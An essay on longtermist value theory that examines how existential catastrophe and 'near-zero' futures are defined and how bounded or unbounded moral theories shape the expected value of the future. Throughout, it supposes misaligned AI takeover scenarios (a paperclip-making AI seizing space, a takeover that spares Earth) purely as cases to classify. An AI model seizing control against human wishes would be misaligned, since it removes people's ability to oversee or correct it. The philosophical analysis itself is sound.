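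In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) on the basic case for better futures, MacAskill and Philip Trammell first count a future as non-survival only if it is worth exactly 0. They soon drop this rule because of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Such an AI might take over and create a future of hardly any value, but on many moral views that future is very unlikely to be worth *exactly* 0, since it might contain a few contented humans, or AI systems with experiences of their own. Under the literal rule, such a takeover would count as survival. Almost all current longtermist work would then arguably count as improving surviving futures, which isn't how most people who work on existential risk would describe it.

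### A band around zero

MacAskill and Trammell therefore count a future as near-zero if its value is between −0.001 and 0.001. They define surviving this century as reaching 2100 without anything having essentially guaranteed a near-zero future. In a forum post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill gives two examples of not surviving: a biological catastrophe that kills everyone, and a valueless superintelligence that takes power without killing everyone. He explains in the comments that his illustrative 20% risk covers every way of locking in a near-zero future, not just extinction, and that his own estimate is a little lower.

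The band is narrow, so treating every future inside it as worth zero changes the expected value by at most 0.001. If the expected value is 0.1, that is an error of at most 1%. But for someone who thinks the expected value is only 0.002, the error could be as large as 50%, and they would need a narrower band.

A future worth 0.001 could still be magnificent. On the linear view, the score depends largely on how much of space a civilisation uses. The Milky Way has less than one ten-billionth of the stars within reach, so if the best feasible future uses most of them, a civilisation that used the whole Milky Way equally well and stopped there would score near zero. If something locked it into that size this century, it would count as not having survived.

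The toy model behind the narrow-target view treats value as the product of several independent factors, which raises a similar problem. About 14% of futures fall inside the band with five factors and about 57% with ten, although nothing in the model resembles a catastrophe. These futures count as failures to survive only if their low value is inevitable by 2100.

Some takeovers also fall inside the band and others outside it. In Forethought's series, MacAskill imagines an AI that cares a little about humanity, takes over without violence, and leaves people a flourishing society on Earth while it controls everything beyond the solar system. On the linear view, the people on Earth add almost nothing to the future's value, which depends almost entirely on what the AI does with the rest. If it makes paperclips, the future is near-zero. If it builds a civilisation that flourishes in its own alien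 way, the future could be worth far more than 0.001. If it simulates the torture of its enemies, the future could be worth far less than −0.001.

MacAskill and Trammell admit that it is unintuitive to divide AI takeovers and human coups between the two categories. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found the line very blurry. They also don't think the average value of futures outside human control is close to zero, and they want some people to work on raising it. A model that counted all those futures as worth zero would show no benefit from that work.

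Futures of astronomical suffering also count as "survival", because their value is far from zero. This is an odd use of the word, but grouping them with extinction would treat their value as about zero.

### How the threshold changes the two numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to extinction, 30% to an AI takeover, and 50% to other futures with an average value of 0.2. Let S be the probability of avoiding a near-zero future, and let F be the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The table shows S and F when takeover futures fall just inside the near-zero band and when they fall just outside it.

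| | Takeover futures worth 0.0005 | Takeover futures worth 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| S × F | 0.1 | 0.1006 |
| S/F | 2.5 | 6.4 |

When takeover futures are worth 0.002, they count as survival, so S rises by 30 percentage points. But including them also lowers the average value of the surviving futures from 0.2 to about 0.126 ((0.3 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.8). The expected value of the whole future therefore barely changes, rising from 0.1 to 0.1006.

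The ratio of S to F changes much more. Adding one percentage point to F raises expected value by 0.01 × S, and adding one percentage point to S raises it by 0.01 × F, so a percentage point of F is worth 2.5 times as much as a percentage point of S in one column and 6.4 times as much in the other. A forecaster who looked only at this ratio might decide that making surviving futures better had become far more urgent, even though she had only revised the value of a takeover from almost nothing to slightly more.

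A percentage point of S consists of futures with an average value of 0.2 in the left-hand column, whereas three-eighths of it consists of takeovers in the right-hand column. The value of any real project stays nearly the same. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeovers to the other futures adds about 0.002 in both cases, but it counts as raising S on the left and F on the right. Two people who quote different ratios may therefore agree about almost everything except how to classify takeovers.

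A takeover can also cross the line when the forecaster's view of takeovers hasn't changed. Suppose she starts with the right-hand column and then learns that the best feasible future is ten times as good as she had thought. All the other scores fall tenfold. A takeover is now worth 0.0002, which is inside the band, so her probability of survival, S, drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even though all she has learned is that humanity could achieve more.

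### Catastrophe as a large loss

Greaves considers several other definitions of existential catastrophe that depend on how much value an event takes away, not on whether the value left is close to zero.

On one possible definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living through a totalitarian takeover could then never be certain that it was a catastrophe, because the regime might fall. Helping someone across the road could also turn out to be an existential catastrophe, because it might change who is born later, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator a century from now. Greaves finds this verdict a little strange, though not clearly wrong.

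She prefers to define catastrophe by expected value. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if:

E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The formula contains only differences in value, so it gives the same answer wherever one puts the zero.

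E_C has to reflect what the event would cause, not what people would infer from hearing about it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery didn't cause the catastrophe, which happened when the dictatorship took over.

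On this definition, a takeover worth 0.002 in the forecaster's example is a catastrophe, because it lowers expected value from about 0.1 to 0.002, which is 98% of the loss from extinction. Under MacAskill and Trammell's rule, the same takeover counts as survival. Writers on this subject have used several other cut-offs, some in passing.

| Source | What counts as near-zero or catastrophic | Does a takeover worth 0.002 count? |
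|---|---|---|
| Literal zero | Futures worth exactly 0 | No |
| MacAskill and Trammell | Futures within 0.001 of 0 | No |
| MacAskill's research agenda in Forethought's series | Futures with less than 1% of possible value | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt's comment on Forethought's summary | Lock-ins that leave less than 10% of the value there would otherwise have been | Yes |
| Greaves | Events that remove a large fraction of expected value, such as 50% or 90% | Yes |

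Greaves's definition matches the ordinary use of "catastrophe" better than a fixed band, especially for someone who expects the future to fall far short of the best feasible one. It also covers futures far worse than extinction, since these lose more than 100% of expected value. But it is less suitable for a model that counts catastrophes as zero, because the value left after a catastrophe can be substantial. If takeover futures in the example were worth 0.05, expected value would be 0.115. A takeover would remove more than half of that, so it would count as a catastrophe if α is 50%. Treating takeovers as zero would leave out 0.015, or 13% of expected value.

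Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's *potential*. Greaves thinks this definition misses obvious catastrophes if potential means the value of the best future still possible. She gives the example of a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Humanity has kept its potential because the best future is still possible, but it may have lost 99% of its expected value. Potential could instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity always acted as well as possible, but a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because people won't act that way. Greaves concludes that the idea of potential works only if it amounts to expected value.

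Her dictatorship is also a hard case for the band. If the regime is worth 0 and there is a 1% chance of overthrowing it and restoring a future worth 0.2, the expected value is 0.002, just outside the band. Whether humanity has survived then depends on whether a 99% chance of a worthless future "essentially guarantees" one, and MacAskill and Trammell don't say how high the chance must be.

A definition based on total value can also count a brief disaster as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which everything returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction. She suggests that the definition might require a permanent loss, since the cases that worry people in practice would lower the value of the whole future.

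### If other life would take our place

So far, extinction has had a value of 0 because it leaves no Earth-originating intelligent life to make a difference. But MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. They also think there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

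A civilisation descended from another Earth species would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would count towards S. Suppose the forecaster's 20% chance of extinction comes entirely from a pandemic, and that after such an extinction there is a 60% chance that another species would build a civilisation whose future was not near-zero in value. Twelve of those 20 percentage points then belong to S. This makes preventing the pandemic less valuable than it seemed, though perhaps only slightly if the other species would do much worse than we would.

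If aliens would have used some of the resources we use well, the difference we make is smaller than the total good we do with them.

MacAskill and Trammell write f for the expected value of our future and f* for the value of a best feasible one, both before allowing for aliens. A is the share of our resources that aliens would use, on average, if we weren't here. They assume that the two civilisations would divide the disputed resources evenly, that both would use resources equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Our presence then deprives aliens of resources with which they would have produced fA/2, and subtracting this from both values gives:

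F = (f − fA/2)/(f* − fA/2)

If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is 0.5, F falls from 0.10 to 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077. The average future is now a smaller fraction of the best because the same subtraction removes a large share of a mediocre future's value and very little of an excellent one's.

The formula seems to leave out the resources we would lose to aliens. If A is 1, aliens would use everything we could, and use it as well as we would on average. Our existence should then make no difference on average, so F should be 0, but the formula gives about 0.053. If we also subtract the half of the disputed resources that we would lose, the numerator becomes f − fA and the denominator becomes f* − f*A/2 − fA/2. F in the original example is then about 0.069. This correction strengthens MacAskill and Trammell's conclusion that aliens make F lower than it looks.

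Suppose a misaligned AI takes over and fills its share of space with structures that are neither good nor bad. This deprives aliens of those resources, so the future's value is −fA/2, or −0.025 in the example. That is 25 times as far from zero as the edge of the band, so the takeover would count as survival with a negative value, and preventing it would count as work on flourishing.

MacAskill and Trammell don't want to make the case for work on flourishing simply by relabelling AI safety. So when they compare the two kinds of work, they suggest moving the zero point for value to a future in which an AI without feelings takes over, spreads through space, and pursues a worthless goal such as making paperclips.

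But on the new baseline, extinction is no longer worth about zero. If intelligent life from Earth simply dies out, aliens keep the resources that the AI would have taken from them, so extinction is 0.025 better than a takeover and falls outside the band. MacAskill and Trammell also say that aliens would still lower F on the new baseline, but it is hard to see why. If the AI would take as much from aliens as we would, that loss is in both our future and the baseline, so it cancels out and the average for our own futures returns to 0.10 of the best. If aliens are likely and would use resources well, extinction and a spreading AI can't both be worth zero, and it would be clearer to give each its own term.

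### Linear and logarithmic axes

Plotting the distribution on a linear axis can also make futures indistinguishable from zero. If the axis runs from 0 to 1 and is ten centimetres wide, a future worth 0.001 is a tenth of a millimetre from extinction at 0. A future worth one billionth is a million times less valuable, but both appear to be at zero.

On a logarithmic axis, each factor of ten takes up the same width, so a future worth one millionth is as far from one worth 1 as a future worth 1 is from one worth a million. Zero would be infinitely far to the left, and negative values can't be plotted, so an ordinary logarithmic graph leaves out extinction (value zero) and everything worse.

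The choice of axis can also make a cluster appear or disappear. The Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution has two peaks on a linear axis, and about 41% of its probability is below 0.1. On a logarithmic axis, the lower peak turns into a long, shallow slope. About 25% of the probability is below 0.001, 20% is below 0.0001, and 10% is below one ten-millionth. The futures below 0.1 look like a single worthless group on the linear axis, but some are millions of times better than others, and only about three-fifths of the group would count as near-zero under MacAskill and Trammell's rule.

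A linear axis is better for judging what to work on, because equal distances represent equal differences in value. On a logarithmic axis, an improvement from one billionth to ten billionths looks as large as one from 0.1 to 1, although the second is worth 100 million times as much. A logarithmic axis is better for seeing what kinds of failure a forecaster expects and how much her conclusions depend on the size of the best futures.

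Distance along an axis is also a poor guide to where probability goes when people prevent a disaster. In the comments on *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, Vasco Grilo argues that preventing near-term extinction may raise the probability only of futures slightly better than extinction, not of astronomically good ones. Similarly, he says, a pen that goes missing from a desk while its owner is away for ten minutes is probably still nearby, even though light could have travelled 180 million kilometres in that time. OscarD, who wrote the post, replies that without a specific argument to the contrary, it is natural to assume the probability spreads over all the other futures.

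OscarD's reply is more convincing for something like an asteroid. If people deflect it, they get the future they would have had without it, and deflecting it doesn't make that future likely to be almost worthless. Grilo's worry is more convincing if the danger is a symptom of a society likely to collapse soon anyway.

### A lump at zero and a signed scale

A forecaster can keep extinction on the graph by giving it a separate lump of probability. A smooth curve assigns zero probability to any exact value, so it can't represent a 20% chance of a future worth exactly 0. She can put 20% at 0 and spread the other 80% along a curve. If that curve has a mean of 0.126, as in the earlier example, her overall expected value is 0.8 × 0.126, or about 0.1. On a logarithmic graph, she can draw the lump as a bar to the left of the curve.

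The lump suits extinction because, if nothing replaces humanity, every extinction has the same value on this scale. Takeovers differ in value, and adding them to the lump rounds those values to zero. This barely changes the expected value, but it hides any benefit from making a takeover slightly less bad. A separate narrow curve for takeovers would preserve those differences. Futures worse than extinction also need their own curve, which could go on a mirrored logarithmic axis to the left of the bar.

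The other remedy is a single scale that is roughly logarithmic in both directions, like the one on the graphs in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*. There, the position of a future with total value V is arcsinh(V), which is defined as:

ln(V + √(V² + 1))

The inverse hyperbolic sine of a future's value V is almost equal to V when V is close to zero, so the scale is linear there and includes zero. It approaches ln(2V) for large positive values and −ln(2|V|) for large negative values. A future worth 1,000 units is at 7.6 on this scale, one worth a million is at 14.5, and one worth minus a million is at −14.5.

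This scale still has a threshold for what counts as near zero, and the threshold depends on the unit of V. If V is the number of happy lives, values much below one life all end up near zero, which is unlikely to matter. But if V is measured in best feasible futures, the scale is almost linear from 0 to 1, so futures worth a thousandth and a billionth again look almost the same. To separate them, the forecaster would have to divide V by something like a billionth before applying the formula. Values much smaller than the divisor will still look like zero.

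The signed scale can also create clusters that aren't there. An ordinary bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1,000 units has a single peak, at 0. On the signed scale, the values near 0 keep their full width while the large ones are packed tightly together, so the same distribution has two humps, one good and one bad, each about 600 times as high as the dip between them. Anyone who saw only this graph might think the future was almost certain to be either very good or very bad, so it's worth checking the distribution on a linear axis before treating the humps as evidence for the two-cluster view.

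## How the choice of moral theory changes the shape

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia, a free and peaceful society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. This future could be worth almost nothing or nearly as much as the best feasible future. Two people who agree about everything that would happen in it could still disagree this much about its value because they have different theories of how value adds up.

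Suppose common-sense utopia uses one of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. On the linear view, value is proportional to the resources used well, so this utopia is worth only 10^−22 as much as a future that uses all of them equally well. Spreading the same society across the Milky Way would still achieve only a tiny fraction of that future's value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

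On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, so additions eventually matter less and less. For example, x common-sense utopias might be worth x/(x + 0.25). The first is then worth 0.8, a second adds about 0.09, and any number of further utopias add at most 0.11 in total.

The table applies both theories to one forecaster's invented probabilities.

| Future | Probability | Value on the linear view | Value on the bounded view |
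|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia in one star system | 50% | 10^−22 | 0.8 |
| The same society across the Milky Way | 20% | 5 × 10^−11 | Almost 1 |
| The same society in every reachable star system | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both distributions have two clusters, but common-sense utopia is in the lower cluster on the linear view and the upper one on the bounded view. Her priorities also change. On the bounded view, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to common-sense utopia adds 0.008 to expected value, and moving one point from common-sense utopia to the last row adds 0.002. On the linear view, the first shift adds practically nothing and the second adds 0.01.

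### Why value might have a limit

Linear views can seem fanatical. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On the linear view, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good.

MacAskill and Assadi report the opposite intuition in their paper for Forethought. They don't think any future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than guaranteed common-sense utopia.

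This intuition counts heavily against the linear view, but it only implies that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001. Putting its value above 0.5 is a further judgement, though many people would probably make it. A linear theorist can also reply that people may have a duty not to take such gambles, however good they are.

MacAskill and Assadi give the example of bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that rises towards a limit, such as tanh. Most surviving futures fall far short of the limit if it is too high, but the world may already be close to it if it is too low. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, a world whose total had already reached 3 could gain at most 0.005 from everything still to come, so survival would hardly matter.

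On other moral views, value grows faster than resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these views very implausible, partly because they would justify a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

### A limit on the value of the whole universe

A limit on value most naturally applies to the universe as a whole, including any aliens. Suppose other civilisations have already produced as much good as 10^30 common-sense utopias. On the same curve as before, adding 10^22 more raises the universe's value by almost exactly 10^22 times as much as adding one. This is because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and even 10^22 utopias are a tiny addition to 10^30. Common-sense utopia is therefore worth about 10^−22 of the best we could do, just as on the linear view, although it would be worth 0.8 in an otherwise empty universe.

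*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves more generally that if enough people exist whom our choices don't affect, many theories that don't simply add up value give the same verdicts as some theory that does.

A view that ranks worlds by average wellbeing can behave like a critical-level view when the background population, meaning the people who already exist, is large. Suppose N people already exist with average wellbeing A, and we add m people with average wellbeing w. The overall average changes by m(w − A)/(N + m). If N is far larger than m, this is close to m(w − A)/N, so each new person counts in proportion to her wellbeing minus A, as in a critical-level view with a threshold of A. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

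For bounded views, however, the result depends on how the curve flattens. On the curve 1 − 0.2^x, each extra common-sense utopia closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the limit, however many already exist. A common-sense utopia is therefore worth 0.8 of the best we could do, whether the universe is otherwise full or empty. The tanh function behaves similarly once the background is large.

Uncertainty about the background matters even more. On the first curve, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is otherwise empty. Common-sense utopia adds 0.8 in the empty universe and less than 10^−60 in the full one. The empty universe therefore accounts for nearly all the expected value of both common-sense utopia and the best feasible future, so common-sense utopia is again worth about 0.8. A view that limits the value of the whole universe is reliably close to linear only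 if the limit is so high that even a full universe is far below it.

The main objection to this kind of limit is that it makes distant, unaffected lives relevant to our choices. How much we should risk for a better future could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on aliens we will never meet.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

Someone could avoid this problem by limiting the value of the *difference* humanity makes and ignoring everyone else. If that limit is low, common-sense utopia stays near the top of the scale no matter how many aliens there are. But this view implies that an option can be better even though it predictably makes the universe as a whole worse.

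Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4 units. One option adds 6 units either way, for a total of 6 or 10. The other adds 11 units if the rest is worth 0 and 3 if it is worth 4, for a total of 11 or 7. The second option looks clearly better for the universe, because its higher and lower totals are each one unit above those of the first. But on the curve x/(x + 0.25), a certain difference of 6 is worth 0.96, while an even chance of 11 or 3 averages 0.95, so this view favours the first option.

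Economists and philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that it arises when people care about the difference they make and are averse to risk, and that such people can collectively defeat their own aims. Suppose a thousand groups each choose between adding 6 units for certain and an independent even chance of adding 11 or 3. Together they add 6,000 units if they all play safe, but will almost certainly add about 7,000 if they all gamble.

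This is a serious objection to the view as an account of what makes the universe better. It is less serious for someone who only wants to describe what she personally cares about, but she isn't trying to measure the value of the future impartially.

### Totalling goods and bads separately

A theory that limits how much difference humanity can make also needs a rule for counting suffering. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, measured so that equal amounts cancel at small scales. Let v be the bounded function that converts these amounts into value. The future is worth v(g) + v(−b) if we apply v to the good and bad separately, or v(g − b) if we subtract the bad from the good first.

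Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one with 5 units of good and no bads. We can value goods using the same curve as before and bads using its mirror image. If we value goods and bads separately and then add the results, the first future is worth 0.98 − 0.8, or about 0.18, and the second is worth 0.95. If we subtract bads from goods before applying the curve, the first is worth 0.97, slightly more than the second.

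If goods and bads are totalled separately, a very small share of bads can remove much of the value of a huge civilisation. Suppose people fill all 10^22 star systems with flourishing societies, except for one that contains as much misery as common-sense utopia contains happiness. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.8, which leaves 0.2. Even if it is worth only 0.5, the future is worth at most about half of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people today spending one part in 10^22 of world wealth (about $400 trillion) on bad things, which would be four millionths of a cent.

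Copying common-sense utopia on this scale would bring the total value close to zero. Suppose a billionth of what happens there is bad, perhaps because people still suffer from grief and accidents. One such society is worth almost exactly 0.8. But 10^22 of them contain as much bad as 10^13 star systems full of misery, so the totals for good and bad are both practically at their limits and cancel out. This result is at least as strange as the fanaticism that makes people want a limit.

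A limit on badness causes another problem. If a future already contains 100 star systems of misery, its bads are worth −0.9975, so any amount of further misery can lower its value by at most another 0.0025. Adding 100 million wonderfully happy people, a thousandth of common-sense utopia, raises its value by 0.004, so on this view adding both would make the future better.

Most people would want to remove the limit on bads, or at least make bads count for more, but then even less suffering would be enough to keep a large civilisation below half value.

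### Netting goods against bads first

If a theory nets bads against goods, a future can contain far more bad and still do well. The table compares the same futures on three theories. In it, the bounded views use the same curve, each bad unit is as intense as a good one, and every future except the first uses all reachable star systems.

| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate totals | Bounded, netted first |
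|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia alone | 10^−22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All star systems good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one equally bad system | Almost 1 | 0.2 | Almost 1 |
| 51% good, 49% bad | 0.02 | About 0 | Almost 1 |
| Goods exceed bads by one common-sense utopia | 10^−22 | About 0 | 0.8 |

A theory that rates a universe that is 49% misery as nearly perfect clearly goes too far. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection is to the theory in the last row. Under that theory, a future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough good galaxies to offset them has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great, although nobody in the other galaxies would be any better off.

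Exact balance is unlikely, so a forecaster may never meet this case, but it helps show the shape of the distribution. If the same limits apply above and below, almost every large civilisation is worth nearly 1 or nearly −1, depending on whether goods or bads are slightly ahead. The distribution then has two clusters, one far worse than extinction, so ensuring survival wouldn't be enough to reach the good one.

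A lower limit on value also leads to reckless choices in terrible worlds. With 100 star systems of misery, value is already −0.9975. A gamble with an even chance of bringing the balance back to zero or making the misery arbitrarily greater has an expected value of at least −0.5, so it looks like a large improvement no matter how much misery it might add.

### What happens if badness has no limit

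Many people find a limit on goodness more plausible than a limit on badness. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support an enormous number of beings in excruciating pain. They imagine someone who can either let this happen or use a technology that will probably multiply the number of sufferers by ten but might painlessly end civilisation first. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, she should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. They find this at least fairly plausible. However bad a hell is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

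Survival looks very dangerous if the value of good futures has a low upper limit but bads add up linearly. Suppose common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit of 1, and a hell confined to one solar system is worth −1. A hell that used every reachable star system would then be worth about −10^22. Good futures can add at most 1 to the expected value of survival, so a one in 10^20 chance of the largest hell, which contributes −100, is enough to make that expected value negative. If goods also add up linearly, the best future is as good as the largest hell is bad, so the same chance hardly matters.

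Someone who holds this theory could think survival is good on average only if they were confident that the chance of the largest hell is below about one in 10^22. Nobody has evidence that could justify that confidence, so this result barely depends on the forecast.

The theory under which a happy society around one star is nearly ideal also generally implies that extinction would be better than survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that our survival could still be better if aliens would otherwise replace us and were even more likely than us to create a terrible future.

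### A limit that comes from variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, gives a different reason to think value has a limit. On most theories, the best way to use a fixed amount of resources is to make as many copies as possible of the most efficient kind of life. MacAskill thinks a world with a wide variety of excellent lives would be better. He points out that most of us would rather have many different wonderful experiences than relive the single best one forever.

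On his view, possible experiences form a landscape, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience lights up a small area around it, and further experiences in the same area add less and less light. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. The landscape can produce only a finite amount of light, so value has an upper and a lower limit. In a toy version with nine regions, a varied world can approach a value of 9, while a world that repeats one kind of life can't exceed 6.

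Common-sense utopia probably doesn't come close to this limit. MacAskill suggests that lighting up most of the landscape would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that value is roughly linear until similar experiences become very common. A hundred billion people would leave most of the landscape dark unless their society lasted extremely long and varied enormously. For the same reason, one star system of misery wouldn't ruin a good universe, even though this view totals goods and bads separately. The extreme vulnerability in the earlier example arises because one star system there is enough to get close to the limit.

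The view also makes unaffected people less relevant, since lives very different from ours cover different areas of the space of possible lives. But if the universe is infinite, other civilisations may already have covered every area we could, and MacAskill needs extra mathematics to say that our contribution still matters.

The problem he takes most seriously is "cheap suffering". If there is a limit to how bad the world can be, and enough similar torture already exists, torturing another person makes the world only slightly worse, though it is just as bad for the victim. Removing the limit solves this but brings back fanaticism. A guarantee of enormous suffering could then be better than a near-certain utopia with a minuscule chance of even greater suffering.

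### Averaging across moral theories

Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right may want to average across theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by giving equal credence to three utilitarian theories.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
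| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaged across the three theories, the value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. On the combined scale, it is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future and a 46.7% chance of extinction. (The essay gives 54% for the first figure.) This is barely above the 0.5 needed to count as mostly great, even though two of the three theories give it 0.8.

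The calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under all three theories. The theories don't require this. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 10,000 doesn't change how it ranks gambles, but it makes the theory's influence on the average 10,000 times as large.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show why this matters. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which we can take to be the worst feasible future.

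The following averages use the values in the table. Each row has its own units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
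| How widely value varies (with the assumptions below) | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Pairwise judgements about goods and bads | 167 | 1,667 |

The first method strongly favours safety because dystopia is worth −10,000 on the third theory, so a 10% chance of it outweighs everything else. If the upside-focused option carried a 10% chance of extinction instead of dystopia, it would be worth 0.7 on all three theories, and even this method would favour it.

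Variance normalisation, the fourth method, starts with a fixed distribution over outcomes and rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, which is meant to give every theory equal influence. The figures in the table assume a 25% chance each for the best feasible future and common-sense utopia, 49% for extinction and 1% for the worst future. With these probabilities, safety is slightly better, which matches the result Moorhouse and MacAskill report from their own assumptions. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. We therefore need to agree on a distribution before this method can settle the choice.

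The pairwise method puts theories on a common scale by using something each pair plausibly agrees on. The unbounded theory and the one bounded only above both count bads in proportion to their amount, so they should agree on how bad the worst future is. This requires multiplying all the unbounded theory's values by 10,000. The two bounded theories have the same upper limit, so they should agree about goods. On the common scale, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the others, but the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on the others. The unbounded theory therefore dominates, and the upside-focused option wins easily.

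Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the first three rows because those methods depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If theories must agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, someone who learned this should have given the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices such as whether to save a thousand lives. It seems absurd that a theory should become irrelevant to ordinary decisions because the universe is larger than people thought.

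### When the most extreme theories take over

Moorhouse and MacAskill find two methods more plausible, variance and pairwise comparison. Under both, more depends on reaching the best future if value is unbounded than if it is bounded. They conclude that the target is also narrow under these fairer ways of handling uncertainty. But it is hard to give theories with higher stakes only moderately more weight.

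MacAskill and Assadi also consider a method that gives the difference between two specified outcomes the same value on every theory. The two outcomes could be, for example, the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. Suppose we instead use the difference between extinction and common-sense utopia, and call it 1 unit. On the first theory, the best feasible future is worth 10 units, on the second 100, and so on, up to 10^22 on the 22nd. If someone gives the first theory a credence of one half and halves her credence at each step, the last theory gets a credence of about one in four million but accounts for 80% of the expected value of the best feasible future.

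MacAskill and Assadi raise this problem for ever more extreme claims about efficiency. If the series never ended, the expected value would be infinite unless her credence fell more than tenfold at each step.

This criticism has also been made of variance normalisation, but that method does limit how far an outcome's value can be above the mean. An outcome with probability p can be at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above it. For an outcome with a one-in-10,000 chance, the limit is about 100 standard deviations, however much value a theory assigns to it. Extreme theories can still have a lot of influence, but that influence can grow without limit only if the best outcomes also become ever less likely.

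There is also an argument that unbounded theories should have *less* influence here. If each theory has a fixed amount of influence to spread over all the worlds we might be in, an unbounded theory would favor using most of it in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps infinitely much. Bounded theories would then have most of the influence in ordinary, finite worlds. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this argument in a footnote as a way to resist their conclusion, but they don't answer it.

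### How strong the case against easygoing theories is

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral theories are fussy, meaning that few possible futures come close to the best one. On linear views, a future comes close only if people use nearly all reachable resources in nearly the best way. They think views that cap the value of the whole universe, or that set a very high cap on the value humanity can add, are close to linear in practice. If the cap is low and applies to goods and bads separately, a near-best future must contain almost no bads. The exceptions are views that put a low cap on the difference humanity makes and subtract bads from goods before applying it, which they consider a narrow and unattractive class.

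Easygoing theories form a narrow class, but that shouldn't count for much, since someone could reasonably be more confident in one of them than in all the fussy theories together. The best reason for such confidence is our direct judgement about common-sense utopia. Most objections to easygoing theories involve precisely balanced galaxies or astronomical amounts of torture, where our intuitions may be unreliable, whereas the linear view has a very counterintuitive implication for a simple choice between a wonderful society and near-certain extinction.

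An easygoing theorist can also avoid the problem of balanced galaxies. On a view proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, a population's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its size that flattens out. Suppose common-sense utopia has an average of 1, equally intense misery has an average of −1, and size counts according to the earlier curve. Common-sense utopia is still worth 0.8, and so is a civilisation that fills the universe with 90% good societies and 10% terrible ones. But adding one common-sense utopia to 10^18 evenly balanced star systems raises the average by only 10^−18, so their total value stays close to zero.

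This is an improvement, but the view has its own problems. Suppose ten billion star systems have an average value of 1, and people add ten billion more with an average value of 0.5. Everyone in the new systems is happy and nobody else is worse off, but the future's value falls from 1 to 0.75. The view also has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, because a large background population would otherwise make it nearly linear. As a result, it still violates stochastic dominance. If badness has no limit, the view is also likely to favour extinction.

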